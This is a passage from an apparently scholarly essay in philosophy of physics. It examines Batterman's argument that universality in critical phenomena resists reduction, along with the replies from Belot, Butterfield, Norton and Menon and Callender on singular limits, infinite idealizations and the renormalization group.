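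Even a reductionist can accept the identification of universality with multiple realizability, as Butterfield and Bouatta do. Fluids and octopuses raise the same question of why systems with different small-scale makeup behave alike, and in physics that question sometimes has a systematic answer. But nobody has written down a space of possible nervous systems, or of possible currencies, with a coarse-graining rule that makes them converge. Until someone does, the premise shows that the question arises in the special sciences too, but not that the explanation from physics applies there.

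**Separate derivations.** On Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological (D-N) model, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and the particular conditions that held at the time. A D-N explanation of one rainbow starts from the drops in that shower, so the explanations of different rainbows start in different places. A thousand such explanations would show that a bow appears in each case, but the agreement could still look like a coincidence. Michael Fisher made the same point about critical exponents in 1983. If a large enough computer solved Schrödinger's equation for a fluid and the exponent came out as expected, he wrote, we would still not understand why it depends only on dimension and symmetry.

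This is persuasive against many separate derivations, but less so against a single general one. The formula for D covers every spherical drop, and deducing the 42° arc from it is an ordinary step that doesn't involve drop size. Similarly, Gordon Belot (2005), in *Whose Devil?*, reads Hempel as having seen, if imperfectly, that an explanation of rainbows in general needs some account of their stability. Batterman's proposal then looks like a friendly amendment to the D-N model. Batterman replies that this gets the order backwards, because the explanation of a single rainbow depends in part on the general one, which we need in order to know which features of the shower we may ignore.

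**Showing that differences do not matter.** Batterman takes his definition of universality from Kadanoff's test, in which one gradually changes a system's interactions, for instance until nickel becomes iron, and the critical behavior keeps its form. An explanation of universality then has to show why the behavior is stable under such changes, where that stability ends, and why the behavior still depends on dimension and on the symmetry of the order parameter. Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger think that the features the systems share explain universality, and that the irrelevance of their differences is a side issue.

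**Fixed points and infinite systems.** The premise is that the renormalization group supplies the demonstration, which few people dispute, and that infinite systems are indispensable to it. Batterman argues that one can repeat the coarse-graining forever only if the correlation length is infinite, so without infinite systems one could not locate the fixed point. He thinks the explanation also applies to finite systems. A real fluid near its critical point starts close to an infinite critical system, and the pattern of flow around the fixed point accounts for its behavior. Butterfield and Norton both question how much this use of infinity proves.

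**The limits of a finite theory.** If the demonstration requires infinite systems, a theory of finitely many particles seems unable to provide it, because it describes only finite systems. But such a theory can also describe what happens as the number of particles grows, and it isn't obvious that it can't describe the limit too. Several philosophers argue that finite systems are enough to explain universality.

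Batterman's later work sometimes claims less. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, discusses the success of continuum theories such as fluid mechanics, which predict and explain the behavior of fluids without representing them as made of molecules. He argues that a standard attempt to reduce a continuum theory to a molecular one fails to answer the right question about autonomy. A better attempt might still succeed, so the strong premise, that no theory of finitely many constituents could ever answer that question, needs a further argument.

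### Three readings of the conclusion

"Independent of microscopic detail" is ambiguous, and the premises support its different meanings to different degrees.

| Reading | Claim | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Most microscopic differences make no difference to the shared pattern | The first half of 4; also 3, if the irrelevance is to explain the pattern |
| Irreducibility | No theory of the constituents can explain the laws of the macro-theory | 2, 3, 4 and 5; also 1, to reach beyond physics |
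| Self-sufficiency | Macro-level explanations need no support from below | The five do not suffice, and 3 and 4 count against it |

The irrelevance premise is close to a result of physics. If the couplings that distinguish water from xenon shrink under coarse-graining, those differences do not affect the critical exponents, whatever one thinks about explanation or infinity. The premise is limited, though, because the same differences determine the critical temperature and leave traces in the measured exponents of any fluid that is not extremely close to its critical point.

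The conclusion that macro-level theories are irreducible requires nearly the whole argument, plus an assumption about reduction. If reducing thermodynamics only meant deducing each fluid's behavior from its own molecules, failing to explain why different fluids agree would not count against the reduction. Menon and Callender's "core sense" of reduction is stricter. It requires the lower-level theory to explain lawlike claims, presumably including the claim that these fluids share an exponent. But it also lets that theory use the truths of mathematics. The premise about finite theories therefore fails if the infinite limit is only mathematics, since the reductionist may use it freely, but may hold if the limit brings in a new physical assumption.

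Self-sufficiency is the strongest reading of autonomy, and Batterman's own arguments oppose it. In his dispute with Franklin, he objects to starting from the Landau-Ginzburg-Wilson Hamiltonian, a simplified energy function for the order parameter. This function contains only even powers of the order parameter, so it builds in the symmetry from the start. According to Batterman, a calculation that begins this way assumes universality instead of explaining it. Someone has to show, starting from the atomic scale, that the simplified function can represent many different substances. By the same reasoning, we cannot use a theory that omits molecules to show that omitting them is harmless. The demonstration in the third premise is about microscopic differences, so it has to begin with them.

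*Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a commentary on *A Middle Way*, also treats autonomy as largely separate from reduction, which fits the distinction between irrelevance and irreducibility. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, observes that autonomy comes in degrees, and that people who overlook this tend either to demand full independence or to dismiss autonomy as merely apparent.

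### Singular limits

Batterman has defended different readings over time. His early work points toward irreducibility and relies on a distinction between two ways one theory can approach another.

Two equations illustrate the distinction. As ε shrinks to zero, the solutions of x² + εx − 4 = 0 approach 2 and −2, which are the solutions at ε = 0. Mathematicians call this a regular limit. The equation εx² + x − 2 = 0 has a singular limit, in which the behavior as ε approaches zero differs from the behavior at ε = 0. At ε = 0.01 its solutions are about 1.96 and −102. As ε shrinks further, one solution approaches 2 and the other goes to minus infinity, but at ε = 0 the only solution is x = 2.

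Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, applied the distinction to physics. Special relativity approaches Newtonian mechanics regularly as speeds fall. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for momentum is off by only 0.005%. Wave optics approaches ray optics singularly. As the wavelength shrinks relative to the drop, the extra bands of the rainbow crowd closer together and the brightness at the caustic grows without bound, but ray theory has no bands. Quantum mechanics also approaches classical mechanics singularly. Batterman concluded that it was reasonable to recognize "catastrophe optics" as a third theory between wave and ray optics, and semiclassical mechanics as a third theory between quantum and classical mechanics.

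His 2002 book, *The Devil in the Details*, drew a stronger conclusion. A fundamental theory is very likely to be "explanatorily inadequate" where it meets an older theory at a singular limit, because explaining what happens near the limit requires concepts from the older theory. *Chaos & the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* also traces many difficulties about reduction to singular limits, but it explicitly rejects an antireductionist reading and holds that all the sciences are compatible, with detailed links between them.

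### Belot's objection to the rainbow

The rainbow was Batterman's main example of explanatory inadequacy. Wave theory is more fundamental than ray theory, yet he claimed that it cannot explain the pattern that rainbows share without caustics, which are structures of ray theory. Belot replies that the mathematics of ray theory is definable in terms of the mathematics of wave theory, and that only wave theory needs a physical interpretation.

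He imagines a mathematician who knows no optics. Someone gives her the wave equation and asks how its solutions behave as λ/a becomes small. She arrives at Airy's integral, and she can show that the pattern is stable under small perturbations of the problem. To turn this into an explanation of rainbows, we have to tell her what the intensity of light is, that her initial and boundary conditions describe spherical drops in white light, and that her perturbations correspond to changes in the drops' shape. We never have to mention rays. In his review of the book, Michael Redhead made the related complaint that Batterman treats a piece of auxiliary mathematics as part of the physical world.

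Batterman's reply, written after Belot's paper circulated as a preprint, focuses on the shape of the drops. He argues that to say a change of shape leaves the pattern intact, we have to say that the lines of concentrated light leaving the drop still form the same sort of envelope. He identifies those lines as rays and their envelope as a caustic. But he denies that he takes rays to be real, and agrees with Redhead that mathematics can help to explain without referring to anything physical.

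He means something narrower by inadequacy. The wave equation breaks down when λ/a is exactly zero, and he thinks this point of breakdown dominates the behavior near it. He compares it to a shock in a tube of gas, an example he takes from Mark Wilson. Molecules that receive a push catch up with those ahead and form a thin, dense region. If we model the gas as a continuous fluid, the region shrinks to a surface with no thickness, and the equations of fluid mechanics fail there. The surface still determines how the flows on its two sides fit together, so an account of the gas has to include it. He says an account of the rainbow likewise has to include the limit at which the wave equation fails.

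Belot has the better argument about rays. If the lines of concentrated light follow from the wave equation's behavior at short wavelengths, calling them rays doesn't bring in a second theory. Batterman is right that the explanation needs an asymptotic analysis, but Belot's mathematician performs one. They still disagree over whether the limit belongs to wave theory. If a theory includes whatever we can derive by studying its equations as some quantity shrinks, wave theory explains the rainbow on its own. Batterman can resist this only by confining the theory to values at which its equations make sense. Even that may not help him, because Airy's formula applies to real drops, for which λ/a is small but not zero (about 0.001 for green light and a drop of radius 0.5 mm).

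The same issue arises in statistical mechanics, where the limit is taken in particle number instead of wavelength. Whether the fifth premise is true depends largely on whether the thermodynamic limit belongs to the theory of particles.

### From singularities to stability

The singular-limit argument also drew on thermodynamics. *Essays on emergence part I* (2012) follows Batterman's account of how thermodynamics relates to statistical mechanics, and quotes his observation that thermodynamic quantities seem largely independent of any specific claim about what the systems are ultimately made of. Batterman's titles show that singularities and infinity remained central to his work. His preprints in the PhilSci Archive include one subtitled "Infinite Idealizations in Physics" from 2004 and "Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking" from 2009.

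By 2017 Batterman's emphasis had changed. In *Universality and RG Explanations* he calls stability under perturbation the key property of universality. He defines a universality class as a set of systems that one can deform into one another without changing how the order parameter scales. This definition mentions neither singularities nor infinite systems. He still uses infinite systems to explain how to find the fixed point, so he has not given up the fourth premise, but they now serve as a tool for proving stability. In the rainbow case, he had held that an explanation must mention the breakdown itself.

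The newer version is less exposed to Belot's objection, because it no longer depends on which theory the caustic belongs to. It is also weaker as an argument against reduction. Stability under changes to the molecules directly supports the irrelevance reading, and a reductionist can welcome that stability as something we can prove from microphysics. Batterman's position remains critical of reduction because of the claim in *Autonomy of Theories* that a standard reduction doesn't address the type (ii) question, and so cannot answer it.

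*A Middle Way* also proposes looking for the answer at intermediate scales, between the atoms and the whole body, using variables that describe the structure there. The BJPS Review of Books summarizes the book as arguing that these are the "right" variables for many-body systems because they apply across the correct range of cases and so help to explain why the details are irrelevant. Batterman also calls them ontologically superior. This claim about what exists goes beyond all three readings, which concern only what explains what.

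### A restatement from 2026

Sticker (2026), in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, rebuilds much of the argument without the infinite systems. His central concept is "projection", a mapping that makes a pattern visible by sorting underlying states into classes and ignoring the differences within each class. Temperature, for example, groups together countless arrangements of molecules. In his account, multiple realizability shows that a projection is well chosen, because the instances differ in exactly the respects that the projection rightly omits. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, holds for both coins and paper notes because the concept of money leaves out what they are made of.

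Sticker requires a pattern to pass three tests, so that not just any convenient grouping counts. It must survive transformations that nobody chose with it in mind, appear in descriptions with a different structure, and support predictions about cases outside the data that suggested it. He argues that universality classes pass easily because they consist of what survives indefinitely repeated coarse-graining. The first test is close to Batterman's stability under perturbation.

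Sticker's conclusion is milder than that of *The Devil in the Details*. He claims that the higher-level regularities are not tractably available without the projection that defines their classes, but he does not deny that physics could in principle entail them. This adds a claim about usable knowledge to the irrelevance reading, and it depends on neither the infinite systems of the fourth premise nor the fifth premise.

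It also divides the cases differently from Batterman. Sticker calls two theories vertically related when a well-motivated limit recovers the older one from the newer, and horizontally related when no such limit does. He treats ray optics as a vertical case, the short-wavelength limit of wave optics, although Batterman's argument centered on that singular limit. He discusses universality classes among the horizontal cases, along with money and traffic jams. Yet he counts coarse-grainings justified by a separation of scales as well-motivated mappings, and these lead from the microscopic couplings to the fixed point. By his own criterion, critical phenomena look more like a vertical case than money does.

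## What taking an infinite limit shows: Butterfield and Norton

Sticker doesn't use infinite systems, but Batterman's argument usually depends on them. Two philosophers of physics have asked what the infinite limit contributes. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that we can deduce new behavior by taking a limit, so new behavior is not a sign that reduction has failed. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, argues that the renormalization group never uses an infinite system. If either argument works, it undermines the fifth premise, that a theory of finitely many constituents cannot explain universality.

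### How a deduction can yield something new

Butterfield's title replies to the physicist Philip Anderson, who in 1972 defended the autonomy of higher-level sciences with the slogan "More is different". Butterfield calls behavior emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some reference class, such as the system's own parts or smaller systems of the same type. He uses "reduction" to mean deduction in Nagel's style.

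Understood this way, emergence and reduction seem to exclude each other, because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises. Butterfield reconciles them by taking a limit before completing the deduction. In a sequence of systems with N = 1, 2, 3 and more parts, something may hold in the limit that holds of no system in the sequence, yet still follow from facts about those systems. He also claims that a weaker version of the new behavior already appears at large finite N. Only the weaker version is physically real, since no kettle or magnet has infinitely many atoms.

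His simplest example is Henri Poincaré's theorem about a roulette wheel. The wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and an unknown bias makes it stop more often in certain regions than in others. Poincaré proved that the chance of red approaches 1/2 as N grows, provided the bias does not change too sharply from one point to the next. Suppose the probability density rises in a straight line around the wheel, starting from zero at the edge of a red arc. For even N the chance of red is then 1/2 − 1/(2N), which is 25% with two arcs, 45% with ten and 49.5% with a hundred. The even odds are novel, because the bias itself is lopsided, and robust, because other biases lead to them too, but Poincaré was still able to deduce them.

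This limit is not singular. The chances converge to 1/2 as the number of arcs grows, and we need not imagine a wheel with infinitely many arcs. So emergence in Butterfield's sense does not require a singular limit, although Batterman's early work linked the two.

Butterfield's companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), allows a definition of a higher-level term to run to a million pages and to use any mathematical operation, including limits. We can deduce sharp phase transitions from statistical mechanics if it includes limits, but not if we restrict it to finite systems. Butterfield thinks this explains some of the controversy, because "statistical mechanics" is a vague label and each side can choose the version that suits its conclusion. Physicists themselves took time to accept the limit, and Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory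 of Johannes van der Waals.

### The jump that no finite magnet makes

Phase transitions are harder than the roulette wheel because their limits are singular. Butterfield uses a sequence of functions to show that this need not be mysterious. Let g_N(x) equal −1 for x up to −1/N, rise in a straight line with slope N, and equal +1 from x = 1/N onward. Every g_N is continuous, but the rise gets steeper as N grows, and the limit function jumps from −1 for every negative x to 0 at x = 0 and +1 for every positive x.

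Now let f_N record only whether g_N has a jump, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. (Menon and Callender use the same pair of functions.)

| N | Slope of g_N at zero | Width of the range where g_N differs from its limit | Area between g_N and its limit | f_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10²³ | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻²³ | 0 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1 |

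f_N is 0 for every finite N and 1 in the infinite limit, but it does not show how close g_N has come to its own limit. At x = 0.001, g_N is 0.01 when N = 10 and 0.1 when N = 100, and from N = 1,000 onward it equals 1, its limiting value. The convergence is not uniform. For any finite N there are points so near zero that g_N is still far from ±1, but those points lie in a band only 2/N wide. If observation seems to agree with the infinite case, someone who looks only at f_N may wrongly conclude that the real system must be infinite.

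In a magnet, x corresponds to the applied magnetic field and g_N to the average magnetization of N spins below the critical temperature. Butterfield starts from a single spin, whose average magnetization in a field h (measured relative to kT) is tanh h, a smooth curve from −1 to +1. For larger N the curve stays smooth but gets steeper around zero. Well below the critical temperature, nearly all the spins in a block point the same way, so the block acts like a single large spin with magnetization of roughly tanh(Nh), which is g_N with rounded corners.

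For 10²⁰ spins at room temperature, each about as magnetic as an electron, nearly all of the change from −1 to +1 takes place within about 10⁻¹⁷ tesla of zero. The Earth's field is trillions of times stronger than that. This assumes equilibrium, whereas a real magnet can stay magnetized against an opposing field for a long time. Here the weaker version of the emergent behavior is a rise so steep that nobody could tell it from a jump.

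The order of the limits also matters. If N stays fixed while x shrinks to zero, g_N(x) goes to 0, so a finite magnet in no field has no average magnetization. If N goes to infinity first, the magnetization remains 1 as x shrinks to zero from above. Statistical mechanics uses this order to represent iron that stays magnetized after the field is gone.

Butterfield justifies using the infinite magnet by its mathematical convenience and its empirical accuracy. It is convenient partly because it has no surface. In a cube of 10²³ atoms, about one atom in eight million lies on the surface, so ignoring the surface causes little error. The model's accuracy does not depend on how a vastly larger magnet would behave. At astronomical sizes gravity would dominate, and the model leaves gravity out.

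In 2005 Batterman wrote of "genuine physical discontinuities" in real systems. Butterfield reports that by 2010 Batterman had admitted speaking "rather sloppily" and recommended thinking instead of a qualitative change at a certain scale. This later view is hard to distinguish from Butterfield's weaker emergence.

The example, however, covers only jumps below the critical temperature. It describes a magnet flipping as the field changes sign and, with compressibility in place of the slope, a liquid boiling. At the critical point the order parameter vanishes continuously, and the task is to explain its exponent and why other substances have the same one. The functions g_N show that an infinite model can describe a finite system well, but they don't explain why two different finite systems have the same exponent.

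### Sober's defense, and a family of reductions

Butterfield treats agreement between systems separately. In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014), he holds, as he did with Bouatta, that universality is multiple realizability and does not threaten reduction.

Bridge laws for multiply realized properties seemed to need open-ended lists of realizers, but *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* points out that a functional definition avoids such lists. We can define pain as having *some* physical property that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes avoidance. This definition covers octopuses and humans without naming any nerve cells. We can define membership of a universality class in the same way. A substance belongs to the three-dimensional Ising class if it has some microscopic energy function that flows to the Ising fixed point.

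Butterfield relies on Elliott Sober for the rest of his case, and also follows him in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014). Sober's 1999 paper answers Fodor and Hilary Putnam, who had both used multiple realizability to argue against reduction. Putnam's example was a square peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, that fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. He thought the peg's shape and rigidity explain this, and that a calculation from its atoms explains it badly or not at all. Sober replied that the calculation does explain it, but in more detail than Putnam wanted. The geometrical explanation covers many pegs, while the atomic one explains a single peg in more depth, and Sober found no objective rule that ranks breadth above depth.

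Sober's argument works against the claim that physics can't explain why a particular peg fits, or why water's exponent is 0.326. It works less well against Batterman's second premise, which concerns why different systems agree. If someone asks why wooden and steel pegs behave alike, two atomic calculations leave the question open, so they do not give a deeper answer than geometry does. The argument therefore defends the reduction of each case, but the agreement between cases still needs an explanation.

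Butterfield has a better answer, which he develops for quantum field theories, the theories of subatomic particles. Calculations in these theories produce infinities, which physicists can absorb into a few measured quantities, such as mass and charge, if the theory is renormalizable. Physicists once made renormalizability a condition for accepting a theory, and it seemed lucky that the successful theories met it.

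The renormalization group replaces the luck with an explanation. Suppose an interaction is non-renormalizable, which means that its coupling is measured in units of length raised to some positive power D. Going from a very short distance d to a longer distance L, its strength changes by a factor of roughly

(L/d)^(−D)

With D = 2, the coupling is a millionth as strong at a distance 1,000 times longer, so it is irrelevant in the earlier sense, with y = −D. Experiments at accessible energies will therefore hardly detect any non-renormalizable interactions that exist at tiny distances.

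Each theory of short distances lets us deduce a theory of longer distances that is very nearly renormalizable. Butterfield counts every such deduction as a Nagelian reduction, in which the coarse-graining rule supplies the bridge laws. Because one rule works for many starting theories, he calls the reductions a "conceptually unified family".

Using a common method for different systems is not enough by itself to explain why they agree. Fisher's imagined computer could apply one method to every fluid and still leave the agreement looking like a coincidence. But physicists can also study the rule's effect on a whole region of the space of theories, and show that everything in the region flows to the same place. Butterfield recognizes this, and recommends that philosophers take note of explanations that account for a feature of many theories at once by the structure of the space they belong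 to. Such an explanation answers Batterman's type (ii) question of why different systems agree, and the separate reductions follow from it.

But it also changes the reducing theory. Butterfield usually identifies a specific theory with one energy function, a single point in the space. Water's energy function implies nothing about xenon, so no specific theory implies that the two agree. We deduce the agreement from statistical mechanics in general, which allows all these energy functions and lets us coarse-grain them. A reductionist can accept that, because nothing in the deduction comes from thermodynamics. Still, the explanation of universality does not reduce water's behavior to water's molecules, which is much of Batterman's point.

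Nagel required the lower-level side of a bridge law to play some role in the lower-level theory, which rules out a jumble of unrelated conditions. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* sets such extra requirements aside and treats reduction as pure deduction, but in 2014 Butterfield endorsed Nagel's requirement. Under this stricter standard, a reductionist cannot rely on Sober's defense alone and needs the renormalization group to show that the many microscopic arrangements belong together.

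Butterfield concedes that no single coarse-graining scheme works for every possible theory and that many of the proofs are not mathematically rigorous. He claims only that the schemes do not contradict one another and that the result holds for theories in general.

### Limiting properties without limiting systems

Norton's criticism begins by distinguishing approximations from idealizations, terms that scientists often use interchangeably. Norton calls an inexact description of a system an approximation. An idealization is a second system, real or fictitious, whose properties supply such a description. For a ball falling through thin air, "its speed is gt" is an approximation. An imaginary ball falling in a vacuum, where the speed is exactly gt, is an idealization. We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by discarding the second system and keeping the description. We can't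 always do the reverse, because there may be no system that the description fits exactly.

Norton shows how with the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes.

| Shape | Ratio at a = 1 | Ratio at a = 10 | Ratio at a = 100 | Limiting ratio | Limit system and its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius a | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | None |
| Capsule of radius 1 with a cylinder of length a | 2.57 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | Infinite cylinder, 2 |
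| Ellipsoid with half-length a and half-width 1 | 3 | 2.37 | 2.356 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.356 | Infinite cylinder, 2 |

A sphere of radius a has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/a, which goes to zero as a grows. But there is no infinite sphere, because all its points would have to be infinitely far from its center, and no point is. The limiting ratio is therefore a fact about the finite spheres. As a capsule gets longer, its ratio approaches that of an infinite cylinder, so the infinite cylinder is a proper idealization of a long capsule. The ellipsoid has the same infinite cylinder as its limit system, but the cylinder's ratio differs from the limit of the ellipsoids' ratios.

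The ellipsoid's ratio of surface area to volume doesn't approach the infinite cylinder's because the ellipsoid narrows along its whole length, however far we stretch it. A capsule narrows only at its ends, which become a negligible part of its length. The ellipsoid's average radius stays at π/4 and the average of its squared radius at 2/3. For a long shape, the ratio is close to twice the average radius divided by the average squared radius, which here is 3π/4. As the ellipsoid lengthens, any fixed section near the middle approaches a cylinder of radius 1, while the taper moves farther away without becoming a smaller share of the whole.

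In all three cases the limiting ratio is an excellent approximation for large finite shapes, but only the capsule also provides an idealization. Someone who assumed that limits always supply both would be right about the capsule, but would describe an infinite sphere, which cannot exist, and would get the ellipsoid's ratio wrong by about 15%.

Thermodynamics has long relied on a limit of the ellipsoid's type. Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, examines reversible heat transfer, in which heat supposedly flows between two bodies at equal temperatures without creating entropy. If 100 units of heat pass from a body at temperature 10 to one at 9, they create 1.11 units of entropy. If the cooler body is at 9.99, the transfer takes about a hundred times as long and creates 0.01 units. As the temperature difference approaches zero, the heat transferred stays at 100 units and the entropy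 created approaches zero. The limit process exists, but it consists of two bodies at exactly the same temperature, which exchange no heat however long we wait, so no process has the limiting values. These values still accurately describe very slow real processes.

### Infinite systems that break the laws

Norton distinguishes two forms of the thermodynamic limit. In the weak form, physicists track a quantity such as the free energy per particle as the number of particles grows, and note the value it approaches. In the strong form, they posit and study a system with infinitely many particles. The strong form is risky because infinite systems can violate laws that every finite system in the sequence obeys.

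His example is an endless row of equal masses joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. Each mass accelerates according to the difference between the pulls of its two springs. All the masses are at rest at time zero. In a finite row, they stay at rest. In the infinite row, they can start to move, as the following construction shows.

1. Let masses 1 and 2 both move as (1/t)·exp(−1/t) after time zero. This function starts so gently that it and all its rates of change are zero at t = 0, so it is compatible with a row at rest.
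2. Mass 2 can move this way only if mass 3 pulls it suitably. The equation of motion for mass 2 fixes how mass 3 must move.
3. The equation for mass 3 then fixes the motion of mass 4, and so on forever. The same construction works in the other direction.

The displacements grow quickly along the row. At t = 0.2, in the model's units, masses 1 and 2 have moved 0.034 and mass 3 has moved 5.9. This motion is impossible in a finite row because the last mass has no neighbor beyond it to pull it as required. The infinite row has no last mass, so it can start moving by itself at any moment, with energy arriving from infinitely far away, which violates determinism and energy conservation.

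Mathematicians who work with infinite systems exclude such behavior with extra conditions, such as a bound on how far any mass may move. Norton replies that they choose these conditions to make the infinite system behave like the finite ones, so he sees no reason to treat the infinite system as the standard for how real matter behaves.

Other limits fail in different ways. The Boltzmann-Grad limit, which physicists use to derive an equation for how gases evolve, shrinks the molecules to points while their number grows. When two points collide in three dimensions, the four conservation equations are too few to determine the six velocity components. The orientation of the surfaces at contact supplies the missing information for spheres, but points have no surfaces.

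Norton then argues that the renormalization group needs only the weak form of the limit. Each step of coarse-graining equates the partition functions of the old and new descriptions. The partition function of a uniform body is roughly a product of equal factors, one for each component. With infinitely many components it is zero or infinite, and equating two such values gives no information about the new couplings. So the flow connects descriptions of finite systems. Norton compares the critical point on the diagram to "a sphere of zero curvature". One could add a point for it at the edge of a diagram of all spheres, but no sphere corresponds to that point.

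The Migdal-Kadanoff rule from earlier supports him on one point against Batterman, who argued that we could not locate the fixed point without infinite systems. For that rule, we can locate it by solving one equation that does not contain the number of spins. Infinity enters when we interpret the fixed point as a state with an infinite correlation length.

Norton's case against the infinite system as an idealization is less convincing for critical phenomena. The motion of his infinite row of springs is indeterministic, but critical exponents are equilibrium properties, and the Ising model has no equations of motion that could become indeterministic. Norton says only that we generally don't know whether the infinite systems have the limiting properties, so it is prudent to leave them out. His stronger argument is that they are redundant, because by the time we can check that an infinite system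 has the right properties, we already have those properties from the limit.

He concludes that the renormalization group gives a covering-law explanation in Hempel's sense. The explanation derives universality near the critical point from the laws of statistical mechanics and a broad class of energy functions. Since the premises come from the molecular theory, he also counts this as a reduction of roughly Nagel's type. That conflicts directly with Batterman's fifth premise.

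### Two senses of "level"

*Infinite Idealizations* suggests that many people mistakenly think the reduction fails because they confuse two meanings of "level". In one, the higher level is thermodynamics, with its pressures and temperatures, and the lower level is the mechanics of molecules. In the other, the higher level is a system of many components and the lower level is a system of a few, with both described in molecular terms.

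According to Norton, the renormalization group reduces thermodynamic behavior to molecular theory, because the analysis deals with energy functions of large collections of molecules or spins. He thinks reduction fails in the step from few components to many. We can calculate the average pressure of a single ideal gas molecule and scale it up, but we cannot do the same for a magnet. If N spins do not interact, their average magnetization is tanh h for any N, so a field of h = 0.01 produces a magnetization of 1%. A thousand interacting spins well below the critical temperature are almost completely magnetized in the same field. Norton regards mean field theory as an attempt to manage with a few components in an average environment, and its wrong exponents as evidence that the attempt fails.

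The distinction helps with Anderson's slogan, which is about large numbers and doesn't mention thermodynamics. But Norton's word "reduction" may be too strong for the step from few to many. Each stage of the Migdal-Kadanoff calculation sums over one spin between two neighbors, and repeating this extends the calculation to any scale. So we can't get the behavior of many spins by multiplying that of one, but we can deduce it from the law that governs neighboring pairs, which counts as a successful reduction in Butterfield's sense.

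The distinction also leaves out Batterman's central question, which is why water and xenon agree. This question compares two substances, each of which has many molecules and obeys thermodynamics, so it is not about passing from molecules to thermodynamics in one substance, or from few molecules to many.

### What a defender of Batterman can answer

Butterfield and Norton agree on most of what matters for reduction. Both hold that real phase transitions occur in finite systems, that the sharp discontinuity exists only in the mathematics, and that universality is compatible with something like Nagel's account. Both also argue against taking infinity literally, because if a boiling kettle really had a discontinuity, it could not consist of finitely many atoms, and the atomic theory would be false.

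Butterfield and Norton disagree about how useful the infinite system is. Butterfield thinks we must take the limit to deduce the strongest form of the new behavior, and that an infinite system is often a legitimate mathematical object that reveals new structure. Norton thinks the infinite system is at best redundant. They also disagree about emergence. Butterfield wants to keep the word "emergence" for both the behavior at the limit and its weaker counterpart, while Norton finds it hard to understand how a discontinuity that nobody could observe can be an emergent phenomenon.

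A defender of Batterman can begin with Butterfield's admission that the limit is indispensable, which is similar to the fourth premise's claim about explanation. But this doesn't establish the fifth premise, because the defender must also show that a theory of particles may not use limits. Butterfield reports that Batterman concedes that Nagelian derivations will probably work where the limit is not singular. For singular limits, Batterman prefers to speak of "intertheoretic relations" rather than reduction, though he no longer considers the singularities a real obstacle to some general relation between the theories. Butterfield adds that one mathematical formalism can make a limit singular where another, equally rigorous, makes it continuous. If so, singularity is a poor test of whether one theory reduces to another.

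The defender can also argue that infinite systems can represent things that limiting properties cannot. A finite quantum system has exactly one equilibrium state at each temperature, so it cannot represent liquid and vapor as two possible states at the same temperature. Physicists have a wider definition of equilibrium that allows an infinite system to have several equilibrium states at the same temperature. Norton has a reply, which g_N illustrates. We can take the limit of large finite magnets in a weak upward field, and separately in a weak downward field, and then let each field vanish. This gives the two magnetized states without positing an infinite magnet, although the infinite magnet presents them more tidily.

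Norton's claim that this is ordinary covering-law explanation helps Batterman more than it may seem to. The deduction explains universality because one of its steps shows that the differences between substances shrink away. Batterman can accept that the deduction has the form Hempel described and still insist, as he does in his third premise, that this step is what explains universality. He would have to give up the claim that no molecular theory could provide the explanation, but he could still say that the explanation works by showing which molecular details do not matter.

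The defender's best remaining argument is that only infinite systems have exact exponents. To obtain one, we have to let N go to infinity before letting the temperature approach Tc. Norton can treat both steps as operations on functions, without supposing an infinite magnet. But a finite magnet has no exact exponent, while every finite capsule has a ratio of surface to volume. When he says that the results apply to finite systems, he must mean that a finite magnet follows the power law over some range of temperatures, and he does not say how wide that range is or what determines its limits.

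## Whether universality can be explained for finite systems

Finite systems have no exact exponents, so explaining why real materials agree requires showing over what range each follows the power law, and why different materials follow the same one. Menon and Callender take up both problems. They first separate three claims that people make when they call phase transitions emergent, because evidence for one may not support the others.

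### Three grades of irreducibility

Conceptual novelty is the weakest claim. A higher-level kind is conceptually novel if no single kind in the lower-level theory matches it. Menon and Callender use can openers as an example. Molecular physics can account for how any particular can opener works, but we could hardly write a molecular description that covers all can openers and nothing else. This gives us no reason to doubt that can openers exist, or to think that physics cannot account for something in them.

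The next grade is explanatory irreducibility. A phenomenon has it if its explanation needs a novel concept and the lower-level theory can't explain why that concept works. Often the lower-level theory can explain this. Thermodynamics, for instance, assumes that the energy and entropy of a body double when its size doubles. This is never exactly true of a finite body, because particles on either side of any dividing surface interact. But if the forces are short-ranged, surface effects grow with the square of the body's width, while bulk quantities grow with the cube. Statistical mechanics can therefore explain why the assumption works so well for large bodies.

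Ontological irreducibility, the strongest grade, means that the lower-level theory leaves out something that exists. Menon and Callender illustrate the difference with two views of the mind. A materialist might concede that neuroscience can't explain why everyday talk of people's reasons works so well, but still think that neuroscience describes everything that happens. A dualist thinks that neuroscience leaves out the soul.

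Phase transitions would be ontologically irreducible if matter really jumped from one phase to another, as Batterman maintained in 2005. Menon and Callender reply by describing how a gas condenses. When the pressure rises past the point where liquid becomes the stable phase, the gas remains a gas at first. Random fluctuations produce small droplets, most of which shrink because forming a surface takes energy. Once a droplet exceeds a critical radius, it grows and the gas condenses. Simulations of a finite Ising model show the same process, with clusters of flipped spins in place of droplets, so finite statistical mechanics can describe the change without a discontinuity.

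They add that the entropy of a finite isolated system can have true singularities, which might represent a jump if there were one. This second argument is weak, as their own footnote shows, because in a system of N particles the singularity appears only in roughly the N/2-th derivative. With a hundred particles, one would have to differentiate the entropy about fifty times to find it.

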